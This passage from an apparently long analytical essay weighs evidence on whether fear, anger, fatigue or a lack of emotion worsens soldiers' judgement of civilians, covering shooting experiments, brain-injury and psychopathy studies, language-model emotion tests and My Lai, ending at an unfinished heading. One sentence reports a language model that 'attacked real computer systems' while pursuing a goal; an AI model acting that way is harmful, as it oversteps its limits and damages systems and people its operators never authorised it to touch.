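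Gamble, Vettel and colleagues (2018), in *Different profiles of decision making and physiology under varying levels of stress*, asked 26 servicemen to tell friends from foes. In one condition the men received an electric shock whenever they shot a friend or failed to shoot a foe, and in the other only a vibration. They shot more friends under the threat of shock. Heller reports that the researchers attributed this to a wish for self-preservation. But the shock punished both mistakes, so shooting more readily was not an obvious way to avoid it. The men may have been following a habit from training, in which missing an enemy is usually the worse mistake. Gamble and colleagues were more hopeful than Heller, suggesting that expert training in stressful settings helps protect performance.

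*Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress* describes a similar task in a US Army simulator. Five large screens around the soldier show a quarry landscape, where human figures appear in pairs for two seconds. Either both are friends or one is holding a black pistol. The soldier has to shoot only the one with the pistol, which is harder than deciding about one person at a time.

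The newer experiment by Cantelon and colleagues did not reproduce the effect of shock. They put 79 American soldiers in a virtual town, where figures in camouflage walked towards them and they had to shoot enemies and let friends pass. Soldiers who made a mistake received either a shock from a belt around the torso or a vibration. Under threat of shock they decided slightly sooner and felt less confident, but neither their ability to tell enemies from friends nor their bias towards or against shooting changed reliably.

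Cantelon and colleagues also blended the friendly and enemy camouflage patterns to make some figures hard to identify. This affected the soldiers' mistakes far more than the shock did. Soldiers shot 11 to 12% of friendly figures in clear uniforms and 27 to 29% of those in unclear ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Harmless people shot without the threat | Harmless people shot under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
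| Nieuwenhuys and colleagues | 36 police officers | 11.8% | 18.3% |
| Nibbeling, rested | 11 soldiers | 2% | 3% |
| Nibbeling, after hard running | 11 soldiers | 1% | 5% |
| Cantelon and colleagues, clear uniforms | 79 soldiers | 11% | 12% |
| Cantelon and colleagues, unclear uniforms | 79 soldiers | 29% | 27% |

The experiment found no effect of shock, which mostly shows that mild discomfort does not make soldiers shoot their own side. It does not prove that fear is harmless, because the soldiers may hardly have been afraid. Each man had chosen how strong a shock he could tolerate, and the experimenters then used a weaker one where they could. The soldiers' hearts beat slightly faster during the shooting task, but on a questionnaire afterwards the average soldier reported little or no anxiety.

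### When fear sharpens judgement

Some experiments have found that fear makes people better at telling friend from enemy. Becker, Mortensen and colleagues (2011), in *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, asked 249 American students to imagine one of three scenes. In one, attackers ambushed the student in a hostile foreign city. In another, a foreign fighter ambushed the student's friend and then became vulnerable to revenge. In the third, the student visited a foreign market and nothing bad happened. The students then saw photographs of faces on which the letter E, for enemy, or F, for friend, flashed for between a hundredth and a twentieth of a second. They had to say which letter appeared.

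Students who had imagined the ambush were better at telling enemies from friends than those who had imagined visiting the market, and those who had imagined the revenge scene were worse. Students were also inclined to see Arab men as enemies, even though the experimenters had explained that a face's sex, expression and ethnicity had nothing to do with the letter. Fear and thoughts of revenge both strengthened that inclination. A frightened guard might therefore become both more observant and more prejudiced, which would help some drivers and harm others.

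Cantelon and colleagues also mention several laboratory studies in which people waited for shocks that could come at any time, whatever they did. They became better at holding back a response when an occasional signal meant they should not respond. This resembles holding fire, although pressing a button in a laboratory is very different from shooting at someone.

Wormwood, Lynn and colleagues (2016) found a different effect of fear when they tested 81 people from the Boston area within four months of the 2013 Marathon bombing. When the experimenters framed the bombing negatively, participants mistakenly shot more unarmed targets. They were no readier to shoot, but they were worse at telling armed targets from unarmed ones, especially if the attack had affected them strongly. If soldiers react similarly after a bombing on their own road, ordering them to be more careful would not restore their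 ability to tell who is armed.

The old Yerkes–Dodson hypothesis might reconcile these results. As Nibbeling explains, it holds that performance improves as a person becomes more aroused, peaks at a moderate level of arousal, and then declines. Imagining an ambush might bring a bored student up to the peak, and a real bombing might push someone past it. But the peak differs between tasks, and nobody in these experiments measured where it was, so almost any result would fit the hypothesis. The experiments do show that the effect of fear depends on the kind of threat and the task. An engineer who wanted to copy only the useful effects of fear would need to know much more about how it does.

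### Anger and revenge

Anger has a more consistent effect. Jolie Baumann and David DeSteno, psychologists at Northeastern University, published five experiments in 2010. They had people write essays to bring on an emotion, such as anger, sadness or happiness, and then decide quickly whether men in photographs were holding guns or harmless objects. Angry people more often mistook objects such as wallets and cameras for guns, Baumann told Northeastern's *3Qs* in an interview. They did not more often mistake guns for harmless objects. That pattern points to a response bias, because people who had simply become worse at recognising objects would have made both mistakes more often.

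The essays had nothing to do with the men in the photographs, so anger about one thing distorted judgement about another. The same might happen to a guard still angry about yesterday's bombing. Feeling bad in general did not produce the effect, so a sad or disgusted guard would not necessarily see more guns. Arkin's claim is therefore better supported for anger than for negative emotions as a group.

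The experiments are weaker evidence of how many people an angry soldier would kill, because participants pressed keys to classify objects and nobody's safety depended on the answer. According to Police1, Bill Lewinski, who directs the Force Science Institute, a firm that studies police shootings, considered the research solid but warned against applying it too broadly to real shootings.

Wanting revenge may also make people less accurate. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, students who had imagined revenge were worse at telling the letters apart than those who had imagined danger to themselves in an ambush. They also did somewhat worse than students who had imagined only the market, but that difference was not a firm result. Students in every group were more inclined to call a Western face a friend, even when it carried the enemy's letter. Those who had imagined the market tended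 to call angry Western faces enemies, but those who had imagined revenge or an ambush did not. Soldiers who react this way might endanger foreign civilians and also overlook an attacker who looks like one of their own.

People also mistake harmless objects for guns when they are not afraid or angry. Heller cites an experiment by Jessica Witt and James Brockmole in which students held either a gun or a ball while identifying objects in other people's hands. Those holding a gun were more likely to see guns. In another experiment he cites, American military cadets more often mistook tools for weapons after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. A robot does not react this way to holding a gun, but one trained on biased examples could make the same mistake as the cadets.

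### Exhaustion and mental load

Fatigue is not an emotion, and a soldier can be worn out without being frightened or angry. A robot's freedom from fatigue would therefore be an advantage even if emotion turned out to improve judgement. Heller mostly discusses exhaustion separately from emotion, but evidence about the two is easy to mix up because combat usually causes both.

The most alarming figure Heller gives comes from an experiment on Norwegian military cadets that Rolf Larsen published in 2001. After severe sleep loss, 59% were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Secondary accounts differ on what the cadets knew. The result is shocking if they believed that real people were in front of them and that their weapons worked, but if they suspected an exercise, they may only have been playing along. Heller gives no figure for rested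 cadets, so it is unclear how much of the 59% came from lack of sleep and how much from ordinary obedience.

In a study published in 2002, Harris Lieberman and colleagues tested US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs during simulated combat. Heller lists the study under negative emotions, but the men endured sleep loss, extreme weather, hard physical work and verbal abuse together. Their vigilance, reaction time, reasoning and short-term memory declined more than the researchers would expect from drunkenness or sedatives. This is good evidence that gruelling conditions impair even elite troops, but it cannot show what emotion contributed. The tests measured abilities that soldiers need when deciding whether to shoot, but did not involve any civilians.

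Mental fatigue can cause errors without fear or lost sleep. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (2017), Head, Tenan and colleagues had 20 trained infantry soldiers shoot at targets with live ammunition, once after a mentally tiring task and once after an easier one. According to Heller, the tiring task lasted 49 minutes, nearly all the soldiers were good shots, and their error rate "more than doubled (33%)". The 33% is presumably the error rate itself, since a 33% increase would not be a doubling. The tiring task required the soldiers to hold back a response repeatedly, as a guard does each time he lets a car through. An hour of harmless traffic might therefore make him more likely to shoot the next driver, even if nothing had frightened him.

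Physical tiredness seems to matter less, at least in the short term. Half of Nibbeling's soldiers ran as hard as they could for ten minutes before entering the practice house. In the task with the surrendering opponent, fear reduced the rested soldiers' hit rate on armed opponents from 48% to 30%, but the runners' stayed at about 40%. The running may have raised their arousal to a useful level. But runners occasionally failed to shoot a man who was aiming at them, which rested soldiers never did. In *Physical Stress and Determinants of Shooting Performance Among Norwegian Special Forces Operators* (Buskerud, Abrahamsen and Solberg, 2022), 30 men sprinted 200 metres uphill before firing. They still hit the target 92% of the time, although their shots were more scattered.

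An army could reduce fatigue by shortening shifts or by giving the dullest part of the watch to a machine that only raises an alarm. Rested guards would also be harder for an armed robot to outperform.

### From the simulator to the checkpoint

These experiments measure how fear, anger and exhaustion change people's performance, but none compares a soldier with a robot, which might do better or worse at the same task. To find out, researchers could show a robot the suspects that Nieuwenhuys and colleagues used and count how many surrendering ones it shot. The robot would have to shoot fewer than about 12% of them to do better than an officer steering a robot from somewhere safe, and fewer than 18% to do better than an officer in danger.

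The timing also differs. Officers in that experiment fired within about half a second, before they had time to think, while the guard at the checkpoint has about seven seconds. The extra time might let him correct a first impression, or it might give him longer to be afraid. The experiment with approaching suspects suggests that fear can still affect decisions when a threat takes time to arrive, but it did not test decisions as long as his.

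The tasks also leave out most of what makes civilians hard to judge. Participants looked for a gun, a uniform or a letter, and the experimenters had decided in advance which answer was right. The driver at the checkpoint shows none of these things, and the guard has to work out what she intends. So the experiments mainly test object recognition under pressure, which engineers can expect machines to do well eventually. They are much weaker evidence about interpreting the behaviour of frightened people, which Guarini and Bello thought required something like emotion.

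Real checkpoints might produce more errors than these experiments, or fewer. A soldier who might die has much more to fear than a participant who might be hit by plastic balls, which suggests more errors. But armed opponents appear repeatedly in these tasks, so participants reasonably expect the next one. On a quiet road nearly every driver is harmless, and a guard who has seen a thousand of them might be slower to shoot, although a warning about a car bomb could quickly remove that hesitation.

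Police officers are also an imperfect substitute for soldiers, and they vary greatly. Li and Cui describe an experiment in which a suspect pulled out a phone. Novices shot him in 61.5% of cases and elite officers in 18.2%. The elite officers kept their eyes on the object in his hand, while novices often looked down at their weapon. That gap is several times larger than the effect of the shoot-back cannon, although the two tasks are too different for an exact comparison. An army might therefore save more drivers by sending its best-trained soldiers to the checkpoint than by finding a way to keep its recruits calm.

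Finally, the experiments had little chance of finding that emotion restrains people. Most made participants afraid of being hurt. Yet police officers also fear killing someone on duty, which is one of their main sources of stress according to research cited in *Pulling away from the trigger*. The shocks for shooting a friend only weakly imitated that fear, and participants received equal shocks for sparing an enemy. Baumann and DeSteno made some people sad but found no sign that sadness protected anyone. None of these experiments tested whether guilt or empathy would reduce wrongful shooting. A fair test might introduce participants to the suspect's family beforehand, or make them explain afterwards why they had fired.

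## Tests of people and machines that feel little or nothing

If judging people well requires emotion, people who feel less should judge badly, and a machine that feels nothing should judge even worse. The shooting experiments could not test this because they made healthy people more emotional, whereas brain injuries and psychopathy reduce feeling. Language models, the software behind chatbots, probably feel nothing, although some contain internal states that act a little like emotions. Researchers have tested how well people with brain injuries, people with psychopathy and language models can work out what someone feels or intends, and how well they can judge what it is permissible to do to that person. The guard at the checkpoint needs both abilities.

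### Gut feelings and bad bets

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, an area low in the front of the brain that helps to produce emotions. The patients kept their intelligence and memory but made poor decisions in daily life. To explain this, Damasio proposed the *somatic marker hypothesis*, which holds that experience links situations to bodily feelings. When a similar situation arises, the feeling returns and steers a person towards or away from a choice before he has finished thinking. A guard who once saw a colleague shoot a family by mistake might feel his stomach tighten as he raises his rifle, and wait before firing.

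Damasio and his colleagues tested such patients with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* lists the payoffs. Two of the decks have larger wins but heavier penalties. Ten cards from one of these decks win $1,000 and lose $1,250, while ten from either of the other two win $500 and lose $250. A player who drew only from the decks with larger wins would have nothing left after 80 cards.

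Healthy players gradually learn to avoid the rich decks, and their skin starts to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad card. The patients' skin reacted to wins and losses but not beforehand, according to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, and feeling a loss did not help them avoid the next one.

Critics doubt that the game shows this much. As *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* explains, players may work out which decks pay best, their feelings may follow the choice instead of guiding it, and healthy people use very different strategies. Defenders reply that none of these objections refutes Damasio's hypothesis and that other kinds of evidence support it. The hypothesis also leaves room for reasoning, since it holds that feelings come first and contribute to what a player later knows explicitly.

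Even if Damasio is right about people, a machine could win this game without feeling anything. A short program that kept a running average for each deck would soon show a loss of about $25 a card on the rich decks and a gain of $25 on the others. The checkpoint is harder because an army cannot let a robot learn from 100 trials there, when a mistake can mean a dead driver or an exploding car. A human guard learned to dread killing long before he joined the army, but engineers would have to make the robot cautious in some other way.

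Designers might not need to give a robot bodily reactions such as a racing heart. In Damasio's theory, the brain can often skip these reactions and respond as if the body had changed, a shortcut that *Unconscious knowledge* calls the "as-if body loop". A stored warning that made a robot more hesitant in situations resembling past disasters would do a similar job. It would be a functional emotion, which the robot would not need to feel.

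### Moral dilemmas after brain damage

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the same kind of brain damage changes what people consider right. The study compared six patients who had this damage with 12 healthy people and 12 people whose injuries had spared the brain's main emotional areas. The six had generally intact intellects, but their skin responded abnormally to disturbing pictures, and they showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt in their personal lives.

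Each participant read 50 short scenarios and answered, yes or no, whether they would do the act proposed in each. Eighteen scenarios had nothing to do with morality. The other 32 involved harm or wrongdoing, and the researchers called a scenario "personal" if the proposed act was emotionally disturbing.

| Moral scenarios | Example | The patients' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 impersonal | Diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one | Much like everyone else's |
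| 8 personal, with an easy answer | Abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All refused, like nearly everyone else |
| 13 personal, with a hard answer | Smothering a baby to save several people | Odds of agreeing 4.7 times those of healthy people |

If a healthy person had a 40% chance of agreeing to one of the hard scenarios, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a chance of about 76%. Koenigs and colleagues suggested that the patients still knew that one should not harm people and that one should save as many as possible. These two rules conflicted only in the hard scenarios, and there the patients lacked the horror that stops most people from smothering the baby.

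A robot with the same two rules would face the same conflict, but the law of war has already settled part of it. A soldier may not deliberately kill a civilian to save five others, and engineers could program a robot to put that prohibition first. The law leaves more to the commander's judgement when the question is whether destroying a mortar is worth a farmhand's life. Someone with blunted feelings might accept the farmhand's death more readily. The experiment cannot show whether that would make him a worse commander, because that is a moral question.

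Other groups have confirmed the main result. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reports that patients with frontotemporal dementia and with some other brain injuries also agree more often to sacrifice one person for several. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, a stronger skin response to a dilemma goes with less willingness to do harm in healthy people, while patients with ventromedial damage approve the harm without any such response. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the reverse in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. These patients' skin showed more arousal than healthy people's, and they more often refused to harm even one person.

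But these patients are a poor model for an emotionless robot, because they still feel some emotions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers unusually often, apparently out of anger. They therefore have too little pity and too much anger, whereas Arkin's robot would have neither. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that the game used real money while the moral dilemmas were imaginary, so it is unknown whether the patients would actually push someone in front of a trolley.

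The patients' trouble with intentions may matter more at a checkpoint. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they tend to judge an act by its outcome and overlook what the person meant to do, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts. A guard with this problem might treat a driver who hit the wrong pedal like one who meant to ram the barrier. Lost emotion may not be the cause, since the same review suggests that these patients have trouble considering anything they can't currently perceive, including other people's intentions. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, wrote that researchers had still not determined exactly what the area does.

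### Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

Psychopathy seems to offer a cleaner test, since a lack of empathy and guilt is part of its definition. The psychologist James Blair reported in the 1990s that psychopaths have trouble telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people think it much worse to hit a waiter than to wear pyjamas to a restaurant, but adult psychopaths typically judged both equally forbidden. Many philosophers concluded that psychopaths could not understand morality because they lacked emotion.

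The test treats a rule as moral if no authority can waive it, if breaking it is especially serious and if its purpose is to protect victims. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objected that a rule often has some of these features without the others. A boxer can give up his right not to be punched, and blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour may be worse than pinching someone. The psychopaths Blair tested may also have condemned every violation to make a good impression.

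In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues made 109 prisoners sort acts into moral wrongs and breaches of convention, so that nobody could look virtuous by condemning every act equally. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his IQ and his scores on some components of psychopathy did. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

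Two years earlier, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser had stated their conclusion in the title *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They gave 21 of the dilemmas used with the brain-damaged patients to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and to 35 healthy men. A stress test barely raised the psychopaths' cortisol, a stress hormone, but clearly raised the other men's. Yet all three groups judged it worse to harm someone at close quarters than from a distance, and their answers did not differ reliably.

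With only 14 psychopaths, the study could reliably have detected only a very large difference from healthy men, almost a full standard deviation. The psychopaths approved more often of harming one person to help others in eight of 11 dilemmas, but not consistently enough to rule out chance. Nobody rushed the men in the study, and Cima and colleagues warned that psychopaths might answer abnormally if they had to respond quickly, as the guard must with only seven seconds.

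Larger samples suggest that psychopathy is only weakly related to moral judgement. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants, most of them students or members of the public. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation between people. Its correlation with less developed moral reasoning was 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. The overall correlation was close to zero in the unpublished studies, so journals' preference for positive results may have exaggerated the link.

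Averages could still hide a specific weakness. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths made abnormal moral judgements when the cases depended on accidents and intentions, roughly the same kind of case that the patients with brain damage got wrong. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, pointed out that most studies test judgements about physical harm, even though psychopaths respond especially weakly to other people's distress. Such studies could miss a guard who would never shoot an innocent driver but might see little wrong with terrifying one.

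Psychopathy more clearly changes whether people care about others. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, gave questionnaires to 804 American prisoners and compared the 178 highest in psychopathy with the 289 lowest. The psychopathic men reported less concern for people in trouble. They also reported taking other people's point of view less often, but this gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the difference in concern. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, likewise linked psychopathy to low affective empathy across 14 studies with 5,328 participants. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that psychopathic traits among 102 French students were related to what they said they would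 do in a dilemma but not to what they judged acceptable.

All of these people felt some emotion. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies that used behavioural tasks and found no association between psychopathy and how people responded to emotional material. If psychopaths know right from wrong, their emotions may have helped them learn it, so their knowledge is weak evidence that a being with no emotion could learn the same.

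A person who knows that he should spare a prisoner still needs some reason to act on that knowledge, such as pity, pride or fear of punishment, but a robot needs no such reason if engineers have built the rule into it. A language model's correct answer about right and wrong is only text, however, and the same model might act differently while pursuing a goal, as one of Anthropic's did when it attacked real computer systems.

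### Recognising fear without fear

A guard who knows the rules can still harm a driver by failing to recognise that she is frightened. Some of the evidence that people use their own emotions to read others comes from a woman known as S.M. A rare disease had destroyed the amygdala, a structure important for fear, on both sides of her brain. She showed little fear of things that frighten most people, and Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported in 1994 that she also had trouble recognising fear in faces.

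In *Simulationist Models of Face-Based Emotion Recognition* (2005), the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Chandra Sripada used the term *paired deficits* for cases in which a person who had lost one emotion also had trouble recognising it in others. One man with damage to the insula and nearby areas felt unusually little disgust and was poor at recognising it. Goldman and Sripada argued that simulation theory, on which people read others by using their own minds as a model, predicts this pattern. If people relied on general knowledge about emotions instead, losing the capacity for an emotion should not make it harder to recognise.

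The argument is weaker than it appears, because one brain area can have two functions. In 2005 Adolphs and colleagues also found that S.M. did not look at people's eyes, which are the most informative part of a frightened face. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally, so she apparently did not need a working amygdala to interpret the face once she looked there. When nobody reminded her, she went back to neglecting the eyes. Fear may therefore help people by directing their attention, which an engineer could copy by programming a camera to zoom in on a driver's eyes.

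S.M., the standard example of a fearless person, could also feel something very like fear. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that she and two other patients without a working amygdala panicked when they breathed air with a high level of carbon dioxide.

Other experiments test one form of simulation, in which people identify an emotion by copying the expression with their own face. *Blocking facial mimicry affects recognition of facial and body expressions* found that people are worse at recognising emotion in both faces and bodies when they are prevented from copying. But *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza, 2020) found that people who have never been able to make facial expressions can still recognise them normally. Copying may therefore be helpful to people who can do it, but not essential. However,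 people with paralysed faces can still feel afraid, so the second result does not show that recognition works without emotion.

*Alexithymia*, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, provides better evidence on that point. It often comes with poorer recognition of other people's emotions, and *The Impact of a Novel Mimicry Task for Increasing Emotion Recognition* links this to low activity in the insula. But people with alexithymia may have the feelings and lack access to them, and the link is still weak evidence about other ways of reading a face.

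According to *Deliberate Facial Mimicry As a Skill That Predicts Emotion Recognition Performance* (2026), theorists expect people to rely more on simulation when a face is harder to see. In that study, people who were better at deliberately copying expressions also recognised emotions better. But every face was clearly visible, so the study did not test poor viewing conditions, such as a dirty windscreen at dusk.

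### Language models on written tests

Machines offer a more direct test of whether recognising emotions requires feeling them. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief. The models answered an average of 81% of questions correctly, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies.

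Stronger models have since replaced the 2024 ones tested, so the result probably understates what software can now do. Memorised answers may account for some of the score, because several of the tests are available online, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for all five tests, and 467 people found the new versions about as difficult as the originals.

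Software that probably feels nothing inferred emotions from descriptions better than ordinary people did, which is a serious problem for Human Rights Watch's claim that only a soldier with emotions can understand another person's emotional state. The result does not contradict Guarini and Bello's more cautious claim, because the models did recognise emotions, at least in writing. It also does not contradict the separate argument that pity restrains soldiers, because choosing the right word for Alfonso's feelings does not show that a machine would treat him well.

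Only two of the five tests behind the 81% score are about recognising what someone is feeling. The other three are about managing emotions, for example choosing what to say to a colleague who has just lost his job. The correct answers come from experts or psychological theories, so a high score partly measures agreement with psychologists. The models were probably trained on psychologists' books, but a terrified driver might not react as those books predict.

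Inferring beliefs is a related skill. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who understands that Sally has a false belief will expect her to look in the basket. At the checkpoint, a driver may believe that the soldiers are waving her through when they are telling her to stop. If the guard doesn't realise that she has misunderstood, her behaviour will look like defiance.

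Researchers disagree about how well language models track what others believe. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (2026) recounts that Michal Kosinski found that OpenAI's models solved standard false-belief problems about as often as young children, while Tomer Ullman found that trivial changes to the stories made performance drop sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that are hard to follow. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than guessing on those stories.

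Those two models date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about the best software of late 2026. The lesson about testing is less dated: a model may pass a test designed for people without having the general ability that the test measures in people. A child who passes the marble test can usually also reason about a biscuit in a cupboard, but a model that passes may fail when the story changes. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction* (2026) makes a similar point about emotion in its title.

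### Faces, video and missing evidence

A robot would have to recognise emotion from sensor data, and the face is a less reliable guide than it seems. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face alone. Angry people scowled only about 30% of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

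Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drivers are angry and 30% of them scowl, while 10% of the others scowl because the sun is in their eyes or they are trying to read a sign. Even a guard or robot that recognized scowls perfectly would pick out 110 drivers, of whom only 15 would be angry. Few of those 15 would be planning an attack.

Facial expressions also mean different things in different places. In *The Fear Gasping Face as a Threat Display in a Melanesian Society* (2016), Carlos Crivelli and colleagues showed photographs of faces to adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. The Trobrianders matched a gasping face with wide eyes, which Europeans usually read as afraid, with anger and threat. Foreign soldiers, or a robot trained mostly on foreign faces, could mistake a threat for fear or fear for a threat.

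Recent tests use video, often with sound, instead of photographs. The figures below are on different scales, so they do not show exactly how much harder one task is than another.

| Test | What the software had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schlegel and colleagues | Written descriptions of emotional situations | 81% on average |
| *E³mo-Bench* (2026) | The emotion expressed in a single video | 70% for the best model |
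| *E³mo-Bench* | The emotions expressed in a pair of videos | 55% for the best model |
| *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) | Emotion when part of the evidence is missing | Below 50 out of 100 for every model |

The last score, F1, is low if a model often misses an emotion or reports one that is not there. In that test, the models were better at describing a scene than at inferring what someone in it felt. Qwen3.5-plus, for example, scored 6.70 for identifying physical details but 5.32 for inferring the emotion behind them. It might correctly report that a woman is gripping the wheel but fail to recognise that she is frightened.

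*From Surface to Depth* (2026) suggests that this may be because models learn to connect visible cues with labels without accounting for how the person sees the situation. It compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by the people watching. The paper therefore trains models to infer how a person would evaluate what is happening to them, and reports that this produces more reliable results.

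A change in emotion may be more informative than any single expression. A driver who looks relaxed until she sees the rifle, and then terrified, probably had not noticed the checkpoint. *EmoTrans* (2026) tested 18 models on videos in which people's emotions shifted and found "critical limitations" in how the models followed the shifts.

These scores do not prove that soldiers would do better. Schlegel and colleagues say that software already matches people at recognising emotion from video, sound and text, even in natural settings. The newer tests are deliberately harder, and people might find some of them hard too. The answers counted as correct in such tests usually come from human observers, so a model can lose marks for disagreeing with observers who misread the person on screen.

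### From the page to the street

The writer of a test question has already done much of what a robot would have to do for itself. Whoever wrote the question about Alfonso noticed that the supervisor was unpleasant, decided that this mattered and left out everything else. If Human Rights Watch's toy-gun scene were described in words, almost any language model could explain why a soldier should hold his fire. A robot would start with only sound and a moving image, and would have to produce that description before it could reason about the scene.

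Errors at the first stage limit what good reasoning can achieve. Suppose a robot's cameras and microphones give it an accurate description 70% of the time, and it reasons correctly from an accurate description 95% of the time. It will get both steps right in only about two-thirds of cases. Perfect reasoning would raise that only to 70%. Better cameras, or a translator for what the mother is shouting, could help much more.

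The questions also list a few possible answers, including the right one, and nobody in them is trying to deceive the reader. On a street, a bomber may practise looking calm, and an innocent driver has no reason to make her fear easy to read. The test scores also don't account for the harm a mistake could cause. Being right about 81 drivers in 100 would be an impressive result in a psychology journal, but it would be intolerable at a checkpoint if the model shot the people it misread.

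Another difficulty is that the models with the best scores generally run in large data centres, and an enemy can jam a robot's link to a data centre. A robot that had to judge people after losing its connection would need a model small enough to carry. In *Face Is Not All You Need*, the small models GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5-nano scored only 26 and 27 out of 100.

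## What the record of real wars shows

Inquiries, trials and first-hand accounts describe a few wartime decisions about civilians in enough detail to show what part emotion played. They cover situations that no experiment can reproduce, such as soldiers having power over a village after months of losing friends.

### My Lai

On 16 March 1968 about a hundred American infantrymen landed by helicopter beside a Vietnamese hamlet they called My Lai 4. They met no resistance, and their only casualty was a soldier who shot himself in the foot. Over the next few hours they killed hundreds of unarmed people, most of them women, children and old men. The US Army later counted 347 dead, and the memorial at the site lists 504 for the whole village.

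The men had reasons to be frightened and angry. Mines and booby traps had killed or wounded more than two dozen of them in recent weeks, and they had rarely seen an enemy to shoot at. Two days before the attack, a booby trap killed a popular sergeant. After the memorial service, Captain Ernest Medina told the company that it would meet an experienced Viet Cong battalion in the morning, and that the civilians would have left for market.

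In *Violence* (2008), the sociologist Randall Collins describes a pattern he calls *forward panic*. Confrontation makes people tense and afraid, so most of them fight badly. But if the tension and fear have built up for a long time and the other side suddenly turns out to be helpless, they can drive people to attack instead of retreat. The attackers rush forward together, catch each other's frenzy and keep hitting or shooting long after resistance has stopped.

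The landing at My Lai fits this description, since men who expected a battle came out firing and found families at home. But panic is a harder explanation for killing that lasted all morning, and witnesses at the court martial of Lieutenant William Calley described a more deliberate act. Calley told a private, Paul Meadlo, to "take care of" a group of villagers and walked away. Meadlo thought he was supposed to guard them. Some minutes later Calley came back and asked why they were still alive, and the two men opened fire. One witness remembered that Meadlo was crying. He apparently felt the horror that is supposed to restrain soldiers, but he shot because an officer had told him to, which is consistent with the Red Cross's findings on obedience.

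Lieutenant General William Peers, who led the Army's inquiry into the My Lai massacre, blamed several things, including poor training in the law of war, contempt for the Vietnamese, losses from mines and commanders who failed to control their men. Nobody can say how many villagers would have lived if the soldiers had been calm. Robots would not have panicked or taken revenge for a sergeant's death. But they would have received the same intelligence, which implied that anyone still in the hamlet was an enemy, and robots that relied on it would have shot the families too.

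Hugh Thompson, a 24-year-old helicopter pilot, was flying low over My Lai to look for enemy fighters. He and his crew, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn, noticed wounded civilians and marked them with smoke so that soldiers would help them. They then saw an American captain shoot a wounded woman. Thompson landed between advancing American soldiers and villagers hiding in a bunker, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if the soldiers fired on the villagers. He coaxed out about ten people, and other helicopters flew them to safety. Andreotta later pulled a living child out of a ditch full of bodies. Thompson reported the killings at his base, and the commander of the operation ordered the troops to stop.

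Thompson was furious that day. His anger helped save civilians because he directed it at the people killing them, so a finding that angry soldiers mistreat civilians more often cannot hold for every kind of anger. He also had advantages unrelated to emotion. He could see the whole hamlet from above, did not belong to the company, and had not heard Medina's briefing. At first he looked for innocent explanations, such as artillery fire, but he gave them up as he saw more. Some soldiers on the ground also refused to shoot, but they had no helicopter, and most of them saved nobody.

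### The Vincennes

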